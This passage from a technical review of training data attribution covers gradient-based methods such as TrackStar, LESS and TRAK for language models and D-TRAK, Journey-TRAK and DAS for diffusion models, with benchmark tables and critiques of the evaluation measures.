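| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Plain gradient product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
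| Unit length only | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Unit length and optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Unit length and curvature matrix | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| All three, without mixing | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar, with mixing | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% |

Scaling gradients to unit length improves retrieval the most, raising the mean reciprocal rank about fourfold. The optimizer correction and the curvature matrix each help, but adding the correction when the matrix is already in use changes almost nothing. This makes sense because both shrink directions in which gradients are usually large, and the matrix already does most of that shrinking. The correction matters more for a method like LESS, which has no curvature matrix. Mixing in the query matrix mainly improves retrieval.

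TRAK failed even though the same implementation scored 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' 0.42, when each query had only about 300 distractors. The researchers think TRAK's score dropped mostly because it uses log-odds gradients with one residual per text rather than one per token, and does not normalize the gradients. A method can therefore do well at picking the right text from a few hundred but be useless for picking it from millions. However, the researchers tested only a single model, so TRAK also lacked its usual ensemble.

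The Wikipedia sentences were not the model's training set, so this experiment shows only what further training on them would do. In a second test, the researchers searched all 365 million C4 passages. These were unlabeled, so another language model judged whether a passage supported the fact. In a manual check of 100 of its positive judgments and 100 of its negative ones, about one in eight was wrong.

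| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient product with optimizer correction | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| The same with unit length | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 again finds passages that state the fact far more often than TrackStar does, but training on TrackStar's passages raises the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much. This is the same pattern as in the mT5 experiment, now with a larger model, many more queries and a real pretraining set. However, a tail-patch step trains a finished model on an added text, while Park and colleagues removed texts and retrained. A text the model can still learn from at the end of training isn't necessarily the one it learned the fact from.

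Some of the passages that TrackStar ranks as influential support an answer without stating it. When the model completed a prompt about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passages were about other people named Alemayehu, and one mentioned Addis Ababa, the correct answer. The model may be guessing from the name. Other passages were irrelevant. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top result was a podcast about video games and comics.

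With larger models and longer training, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact, which brought the two measures closer together. The researchers take this to mean that better models rely more on such passages. Larger projections also improved the scores. The gains had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions for the two smaller models but not for the largest, which fits the gains that *LoRIF* obtained from larger projections.

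### What unit length gains and loses

Dividing each gradient by its norm leaves only its direction, so training texts with large gradients lose their advantage. On C4, these texts were often long, irrelevant passages. Only normalizing the training gradients affects the ranking.

But normalization discards the length of a gradient, which is part of an example's effect. Suppose training text A has a corrected gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with the query's gradient, while B has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. If the query's gradient has length 1, the influence estimates are 3 for A and 0.9 for B. Removing A should then change the output more than three times as much as removing B, but normalized scores rank B first because they use only the cosine.

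Setting all lengths to 1 changes what the scores measure. It is equivalent to relative influence, an earlier method that selects examples whose effect on the query is large compared with their effect on the model's overall loss. By this measure, B is the more specific explanation for the query, although A is the more powerful training example. There is also no reason to expect the sum of normalized scores over a group to predict the effect of removing that group, which is what the LDS tests.

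Normalization has another drawback for texts that the model has learned very well. Their loss gradients are tiny, and normalization enlarges whatever direction is left, including noise. A related problem may affect facts that appear very often in C4. Passages stating these facts were less common among TrackStar's top results than passages stating facts of moderate frequency. The researchers suspect this is because the model learns very frequent facts early, so the relevant gradients have faded by the final checkpoint.

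Unnormalized scores did much worse than normalized ones on the tail-patch score, which is surprising because that score does not penalize a text for changing the overall loss. The researchers conclude that normalization removes noise, meaning that many of the largest gradient products were wrong predictions of the effect on the query. The test itself may explain part of the result. Adafactor normally caps the size of an update, so a text with a gradient ten times as long doesn't get a step ten times as large. If the cap applied to these steps, it would favor methods that ignore gradient length.

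### Comparisons with simpler baselines

Because retraining language models for an LDS takes so much compute, newer evaluations test attribution methods on practical tasks. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares how well gradient methods and simpler ones select training data, find unsafe examples and trace facts. It includes LESS but not TRAK or TrackStar.

For data selection, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on chosen examples and measured accuracy on MMLU. To test safety filtering, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added conversations in which the model responds safely to a toxic request. The two filtering columns show the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, and the last column shows the mean reciprocal rank for fact tracing. These three columns are for Llama 3.1 8B.

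| Method | MMLU after selection | Finding unsafe examples | With safe responses added | Tracing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 59.5% | – | – | 0.826 |
| Similarity of the model's activations | 61.2% | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.965 |
| Gradient product | – | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4% | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 60.0% | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.991 |

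LESS was no better than random selection on MMLU, and on BBH its 64.2% was below all three random selections, which scored between 65.3% and 66.3%. RDS+, a weighted version of activation similarity, reached 62.4% on MMLU and 66.9% on BBH with about half the computation. These results conflict with those of Xia and colleagues, who mostly used older models and a different pool of data, and so may have had more to gain from a good selection. Still, the later results make it hard to recommend LESS without checking it against random selection and RDS+.

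Gradient methods also had little advantage in choosing pretraining data. For a one-billion-parameter model after 30,000 training steps, selecting data by the cosine similarity of gradients raised average accuracy on seven tests from 49.83% to 50.26%, but took 11 times as much computation as random selection. Selecting data with a small classifier that rates how educational a text is gave 50.63% accuracy and took 7% more computation than random selection.

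In the safety test, all the attribution methods scored lower when the data included safe responses to toxic requests. The methods often misidentified these responses as unsafe examples, probably because the two look alike. WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, scored 0.827 without the safe responses and 0.817 with them. In the realistic case, which includes these responses, a dedicated classifier was far more reliable than the attribution methods at filtering out a known kind of bad text.

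The gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that queries shared fewer words with their sources. BM25 then fell behind, though it had often won on earlier benchmarks where matching words helped. LESS ranked its first correct text slightly higher than the plain gradient cosine did, but its top 50 included fewer of the correct texts (recall of 0.491 versus 0.626).

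Cosine scores beat plain dot products on both tasks where Jiao and colleagues compared them, which agrees with the TrackStar ablations. The benchmark's evidence for adjusting gradients for Adam is weaker. LESS did better than gradient cosine in some columns of the results table and worse in others, but the two methods also differ in other ways, such as LESS's use of several checkpoints.

### Repeated facts and confident tokens

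*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests why gradient methods fail, using facts that no model could have seen before. In one task, Qwen3.5-4B learns 50 invented functions that each return a constant value. The researchers varied the number of documents describing each function from 1 to 50. With $N$ documents per function, they measured what share of the right documents a method placed in its top $N$.

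TRAK's recall fell from about 90% with one document per function to less than 10% with 50, while that of influence functions with EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The other gradient methods, including a version of TrackStar without the optimizer correction or the query matrix, stayed below 35% throughout. The researchers then added one-line distractors in the query's exact format but about other functions, and TRAK's recall dropped almost to zero. BM25 still performed well because every function had a unique name.

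TRAK declines partly because it estimates leave-one-out effects, and an accurate leave-one-out score is close to zero for each of 50 documents that teach the same fact. TRAK's inverse matrix produces these near-zero scores because repeated gradients add curvature in their shared direction. The settings may also have hurt TRAK's results. There were at most 2,500 documents, or 5,000 with distractors, and at least 4,000 projected dimensions, while the ridge term was only a millionth of the average squared gradient length. TRAK becomes unstable under these conditions without a properly tuned ridge term.

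The researchers attribute this result to how methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the function's value, and a score for the whole document obscures their contribution by including all the other tokens. Loss gradients make this worse because they contain a factor of $1-p$, which is small for these few tokens once the fine-tuned model predicts the value confidently.

They tried two changes: using log-odds gradients without the factor $1-p$, and averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document. For the plain gradient product, with 50 documents per function and distractors, the share of correct documents rose from 1% to 35% with the first change, to 30% with the second, and to 100% with both. Averaged over all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

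These gains are for retrieval, but the researchers repeated the removal test on FTRACE-TREX. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured how far accuracy fell. The table shows results for the largest number of removals.

| Method | Usual score | Modified score | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% | Log-odds without 1 − p |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 30% | 46% | Both changes |
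| Plain gradient product | 7% | 23% | Both changes |

Keeping only the top ten tokens mattered much less here, changing the drop by at most six percentage points in either direction.

TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, so its improvement from 8% to 40% comes only from no longer multiplying each document's score by the residual, which is 1 minus the document's average token probability. This fits the earlier eight-example regression, in which TRAK wrongly ranked an example with a confidence of 0.99 below one with a confidence of 0.5. Without the residual, they would score 0.75 and 0.25, which is the correct order.

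But dropping the residual does not always help. On CIFAR-2 it lowered TRAK's LDS by about a fifth, and in the TrackStar experiments, log-odds gradients without a per-token residual performed far worse than loss gradients. This may be because the tokens a model predicts confidently differ between settings. In a model fine-tuned on a small set of facts, they often include the facts themselves, while in hundreds of millions of web passages, many are probably common phrases and predictable word endings. Giving these full weight would mostly add noise.

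## Attribution for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. In training, each image $x$ is mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ at a random noise level $t$, usually one of 1,000:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_1$ is almost the original image and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Its loss on the image is the average squared error,

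$$L(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 .$$

To generate an image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step.

Attribution requires a single number $f$, and a generated image has no obvious one. The image has no label, and the network outputs an image-sized array at each step (3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10). The probability of generating the image would be a natural target, but its gradient takes too much computation. The training loss $L$ is a usable substitute because it is low when the model denoises the image well. But it averages over all noise levels, which can have different roles in forming the image, and Park and colleagues advise against this choice, $f=L$, for classifiers.

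*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the TRAK-based methods into one formula:

$$\tau(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi_m\left(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\gamma_m(x).$$

As in TRAK, $\Phi_m$ holds the projected training gradients under model $m$, and $\gamma_m(x)$ is the projected gradient of the generated image. The methods differ in which function they differentiate.

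| Method | Function for training images | Function for the generated image |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Training loss | Training loss |
| Journey-TRAK | Training loss | Loss at one generation step |
| D-TRAK | Size of the predicted noise | Size of the predicted noise |

A positive score is meant to indicate that the training image made the generated image more likely.

### Journey-TRAK

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) introduces Journey-TRAK, which attributes each step of generation separately. Steps count down from 1,000 to 0, and at step $t$ the partly denoised image $x_t$ could still become many different final images. Journey-TRAK estimates which training images make the model more likely to produce those final images.

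Sampling the possible images would mean running the remaining steps many times. Instead, Georgiev and colleagues remove all the predicted noise from $x_t$ at once. This gives an estimate $\hat x^t$ of the average final image. They add fresh noise to it 20 times, at level $t$, and use the network's total squared error as the output:

$$f_t=\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left\|\epsilon_j-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x^t+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_j,\;t\right)\right\|^2 .$$

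For training images, Georgiev and colleagues keep the ordinary loss, averaged over random noise levels, so one set of training gradients works for every diffusion step. Linearizing the network's whole output would require a separate gradient for each pixel value. They can avoid this because a training image affects the parameters only through the gradient of its loss.

The scores change a lot during generation. For one generated horse, the share of possible final images that a classifier recognized as horses rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500. Horses began to appear among the highest-scoring training images at around step 575, and among the lowest-scoring ones after about step 500. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then no training image could change the result from a horse to something else, so the remaining influence was on features such as its color.

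A single training image can change from helpful to harmful between steps. For a generated red car on a grey background, a photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score at early steps and the lowest at later ones. Scores for steps at least 500 apart were nearly uncorrelated on average. Some of this variation may be noise in the scores, which would also lower the correlation.

Georgiev and colleagues computed the scores from 100 models trained on CIFAR-10 and a smaller ensemble trained on MS COCO. They measured the LDS at every hundredth step, training five models on each of 100 random halves of each dataset. Only Journey-TRAK predicted the effects of retraining throughout generation on both datasets, though pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially in the early steps.

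They also removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring images for a given $x_{400}$, retrained, and used the new model only from step 400 to step 300. This changed the distribution of final images more than removing the nearest neighbors in pixel space or CLIP's representation space.

Another test is to remove some training images, retrain the model, and compare the images generated from the same starting noise before and after. This works because diffusion models trained independently on the same data turn the same noise into nearly identical images. Georgiev and colleagues ran this test for 60 CIFAR-10 images and found that removing the training images with high scores at step 300 had a large effect on the final image. Unlike the LDS, this test does not depend on a choice of $f$.

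### D-TRAK and its unexpected outputs

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) started with TRAK using gradients of the training loss, and found by chance that gradients of other functions worked better. They call the resulting method D-TRAK. The table gives the LDS for a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and horses, with gradients from 100 noise levels and $k=4{,}096$. The LDS measures changes in the training loss, whichever function's gradients are used.

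| Function used for the gradients | Held-out images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| Loss with the weights of the likelihood bound | 0.091 | 0.038 |
| Squared length of the predicted noise | 0.308 | 0.226 |
| Average of the predicted noise | 0.292 | 0.208 |
| Length, or sum of absolute values | 0.30–0.31 | 0.22 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.115 | 0.081 |

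The likelihood bound has the best theoretical justification but did worst. The squared length of the predicted noise, $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, became D-TRAK's standard choice, although it doesn't compare the prediction with the true noise.

The gradients of the squared length are useful for predicting changes in the loss, but this does not make the squared length a better output to attribute, because they do not predict changes in the squared length itself. When Zheng and colleagues measured the LDS on those changes, every method scored close to zero, including D-TRAK (0.006 on held-out images and 0.002 on generated ones).

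The chain rule gives a partial explanation. Let $J$ be the table of gradients of the predicted noise, with one row per pixel value. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L=2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top J\right],\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_\theta^\top J\right].$$

The gradients of the loss and of the squared length are both weighted sums of the rows of $J$. If the noise in two pixels is 1.0 and −1.0 and the network predicts 0.9 and −0.8, their rows have weights of −0.1 and 0.2 in the loss gradient, and 0.9 and −0.8 in the gradient of the squared length. Zheng and colleagues infer that the squared length retains more of the information in $J$.

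They tested this with the weights $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\,\epsilon$, which give TRAK at $\eta=0.5$ and D-TRAK at $\eta=1$. The LDS was lowest at 0.5 and rose towards both ends, as expected if the network predicts most of the noise correctly. The weights at $\eta=0$ are then almost the same as at $\eta=1$ but with the opposite sign (−1.0 and 1.0 in the example), and the sign cancels because it applies to both the query and the training images. At $\eta=0.5$ the two terms nearly cancel, leaving only the prediction error.

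D-TRAK also beat TRAK on four other datasets. The table gives the LDS for generated images with $k=32{,}768$ and a single model. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the two ArtBench sets contain paintings in two and five styles, respectively. For ArtBench, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with LoRA adapters. They trained the other models from scratch.

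| Dataset | Training images | CLIP similarity | TRAK, 100 noise levels | D-TRAK, 10 levels | D-TRAK, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 0.040 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.017 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| CelebA | 5,000 | 0.030 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 | 0.087 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.239 |

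Journey-TRAK scored between 0.073 and 0.133 on these datasets, but Zheng and colleagues had averaged its attribution scores over steps, which is not its intended use. They also compared the methods at single steps by removing 1,000 training images and retraining. Removing the images selected by D-TRAK, which used the same scores for every step, changed the generated images more than removing those selected by Journey-TRAK with an ensemble of eight models, though Georgiev and colleagues had used much larger ensembles.

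### Noise levels, projection and the ridge term

Each extra noise level requires another gradient for every image, so D-TRAK's good results with 10 levels are a practical advantage. On CIFAR-2 with $k=4{,}096$, going from 10 to 1,000 levels still raised the LDS for generated images, from 0.051 to 0.155 for TRAK and from 0.162 to 0.239 for D-TRAK. With a fixed budget of 100 gradients per image, 100 noise levels with one noise sample each worked better than 10 levels with ten noise samples each.

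TRAK is also more sensitive than D-TRAK to which levels are included. Its LDS on CIFAR-2 was 0.161 with 100 evenly spaced levels but only 0.090 with the 100 lowest. D-TRAK's scores were 0.260 and 0.252, respectively.

A larger $k$ improved both methods until the gains leveled off. Increasing $k$ from 4,096 to 32,768 raised the LDS from 0.121 to 0.159 for TRAK and from 0.226 to 0.257 for D-TRAK. With 32,768 dimensions and only 5,000 training images, the ridge term is essential.

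Zheng and colleagues found that $\lambda$ strongly affected the LDS and tried values from 0.01 to 5 million. They chose the best value for each method on the LDS benchmark itself. This is fair to both methods, but the reported scores are higher than a user without retrained models should expect. For practical use, they suggest choosing $\lambda$ on a smaller benchmark or by looking at the top-scoring images, though the latter risks selecting for visual similarity instead of influence.

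Part of D-TRAK's lead also depends on which checkpoint the gradients come from. D-TRAK worked best at the final checkpoint, while TRAK worked better at an earlier one. On ArtBench-2, TRAK roughly matched D-TRAK when it used its best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels. Zheng and colleagues consider it unrealistic to compute that many gradients per image, and finding the best checkpoint requires retrained models.

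Ensembles helped less than they do for classifiers. Averaging over eight models rather than one raised the LDS for generated CIFAR-2 images from 0.175 to 0.207 for TRAK and from 0.249 to 0.278 for D-TRAK. One reason may be that independently trained models generate similar images, which suggests that random seeds matter less here. On ArtBench-2, using eight models nearly eliminated the difference between the two methods, with an LDS of 0.265 for TRAK and 0.272 for D-TRAK. Datamodels fitted to 512 networks reached an LDS of only 0.128 on CIFAR-2.

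### Diffusion Attribution Score

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, argue that changes in the loss are the wrong thing to measure. The loss compares a model's prediction with the true noise, so it can stay the same when the prediction changes. If the true noise in a pixel is 1.0, predictions of 0.9 and 1.1 have the same squared error. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the predictions of the original and retrained models directly:

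$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(x_t,t)\|^2,$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after retraining without image $i$.

They tested the argument by generating 60 images, removing 1,000 random training images, retraining the model, and generating the images again from the same noise. The pixel distance between the old and new images correlated at 0.485 with the change in predictions and 0.257 with the change in loss. This supports the new measure, though the sample is small and neither correlation is high.

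Their method, DAS, linearizes the predicted noise and estimates the parameter change with one Newton step. At a given noise level, with $J(x)$ for the generated image and $J_i$ for training image $i$, the score is

$$\tau(x)_i=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\|\frac{J(x)\left(\sum_j J_j^\top J_j\right)^{-1}J_i^\top r_i}{1-h_i}\right\|^2 .$$

Here $r_i$ is the error in the predicted noise and $h_i$ is the leverage. DAS restores two terms that D-TRAK leaves out. The derivation of the denominator is loose because it uses the Sherman–Morrison formula for a single outer product, but an image contributes an outer product for every pixel value.

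Lin and colleagues evaluated DAS on D-TRAK's benchmark, with the training loss as the measured output and 100 noise levels.

| Dataset | D-TRAK, generated | DAS, generated | D-TRAK, held-out | DAS, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.257 | 0.307 | 0.337 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.237 | 0.206 | 0.332 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.265 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.408 |
| ArtBench-5 | 0.239 | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.377 |

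DAS was also better at finding training images whose removal changes the model's output. Removing the 1,000 top-scoring images and retraining changed the generated CIFAR-2 images by a median pixel distance of 5.90 for TRAK, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 10.58 for DAS. This test is fairly lenient, because 1,000 images are a fifth of the training set and a large change in any direction scores well.

The empirical results are stronger than the theory behind them. DAS scores are squared lengths, so they cannot be negative, and their sum cannot reflect effects that cancel. If removing one image raises a prediction by 0.1 and removing another lowers it by 0.1, their squared effects add up to 0.02, but removing both may leave the prediction unchanged.

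Lin and colleagues justify using the loss in the benchmark by arguing that, for an optimal noise predictor, the change in loss equals the squared change in predictions. The correlations of 0.257 and 0.485 suggest that this equality does not hold in practice. If it did, there would be little reason to object to the loss.

They argue that D-TRAK succeeds because the squared length removes the true noise from the comparison, although it reduces a whole array to one number. For example, the predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length. This explanation conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' finding that D-TRAK cannot predict changes in the squared length.

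Some of the difference between methods may also come from how well each is regularized. The DAS formula has no ridge term, but when there are more projected dimensions than training images, its matrix cannot be inverted without one or some substitute.

### A Gauss–Newton influence function

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, focus on the curvature matrix. They show that a diffusion model has more than one Gauss–Newton matrix, depending on which part of the calculation is linearized. One option linearizes the predicted noise and keeps the squared error as the outer loss:

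$$F_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}\left[2\,J^\top J\right].$$

The other linearizes the exponential of the negative loss and gives

$$F_{\text{loss}}=\frac1n\sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i)^\top .$$

The second matrix, which TRAK-style methods use when they take gradients of the loss, equals the Hessian only under a much less plausible assumption. It can also miss curvature entirely. For example, if a single output for an image has a slope of 1 with respect to a parameter, and the prediction errors under two noise samples are 0.5 and −0.5, then the loss gradients are 1 and −1. These average to zero, so the image adds nothing to $F_{\text{loss}}$, but it adds 2, the true curvature, to $F_{\text{model}}$.

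Computing $J$ in full would take thousands of gradients per image. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead add random noise to the network's prediction, treat the result as the target, and compute the gradient of the squared error. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives $J^\top J$ up to a constant. They then approximate this matrix with EK-FAC or K-FAC, neither of which requires random projection. K-FAC omits EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction.

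These sampled gradients are random combinations of the rows of $J$. D-TRAK's gradients are roughly random combinations of those rows too, because the predicted noise resembles random noise. D-TRAK's matrix may therefore be closer to $F_{\text{model}}$ than TRAK's, which could explain part of D-TRAK's advantage. The match is inexact because D-TRAK averages gradients over noise levels before taking outer products.

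Mlodozeniec and colleagues report a higher LDS than earlier methods and larger effects from removing the top-scoring images and retraining. They say they did no method-specific tuning, which would be an advantage over choosing $\lambda$ on the benchmark. Their method is harder to compare directly with DAS because Lin and colleagues treat this work as concurrent and leave it out of their CIFAR and ArtBench tables.

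### Newer approaches

Later work often follows D-TRAK's evaluation. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, uses the LDS from Zheng and colleagues, again with the training loss as the output. A shared evaluation makes results easier to compare, but Lin and colleagues' objection to the loss then applies to the benchmark as well as the methods.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, consider current methods too unreliable for real use. They instead use unlearning, fine-tuning a second copy of the model with a bounded form of gradient ascent, which increases a loss instead of reducing it. They then measure how this copy differs from the original on the same noise samples. They report large improvements over existing methods on three datasets.

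In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods need either a gradient for every training image or a new optimization for every query. Their first method, TID, estimates how the model's local denoising direction would change. Like Mlodozeniec and colleagues, they use factored curvature instead of random projection, and they do not need to store a gradient for each image. They then train a second network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. Once trained, TIDE needs no gradients, but it is likely to inherit the errors in TID's rankings.

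Other work changes what is attributed. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) takes a property of a whole text-to-image model, rather than of one image, and divides credit for it among the people or organizations that contributed data. *Concept-TRAK* attributes a single concept within an image, such as its shape or color.

### Results that rest on similar images

Much of the evidence about concepts and parts of images does not involve retraining. Georgiev and colleagues also computed scores for hand-drawn regions of an image by counting only the prediction error inside the region. They judged by eye that the top-scoring training images matched the objects in those regions. Zheng and colleagues observed that D-TRAK's top images looked more like the generated ones than TRAK's did. Such resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since CLIP similarity had an LDS below 0.09 on all five datasets.

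*Concept-TRAK* uses a more controlled test. The researchers trained models on images labeled with a shape and a color but left out every red triangle. They generated both familiar and unseen combinations and counted an attribution as correct if the top-scoring training images contained the concept. For the color of a generated red triangle, any red image counts as correct. This criterion is sensible when the model could have learned the color only from red images, but it doesn't show which of those images mattered most. The paper compares its method with TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS, and acknowledges that these were not designed for single concepts.

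For text-to-image models, *Concept-TRAK* uses the existing AbC benchmark, which tunes a pretrained model on chosen images so that the correct source of a new image is known in advance. The retraining tests on ArtBench also cover only fine-tuning images. They rank at most 12,500 paintings that Zheng and colleagues used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, and they do not measure the influence of the far larger pretraining set.

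Searching a pretraining set would also require shortcuts. Lin and colleagues suggest using CLIP to pick the 1,000 training images most similar to the generated one and giving every other image a score of zero. This worked in their test on CIFAR-2, where 1,000 images were a fifth of the training set. In a set of billions, a shortlist of 1,000 would exclude nearly every image, including any influential one that looks different from the generated image.
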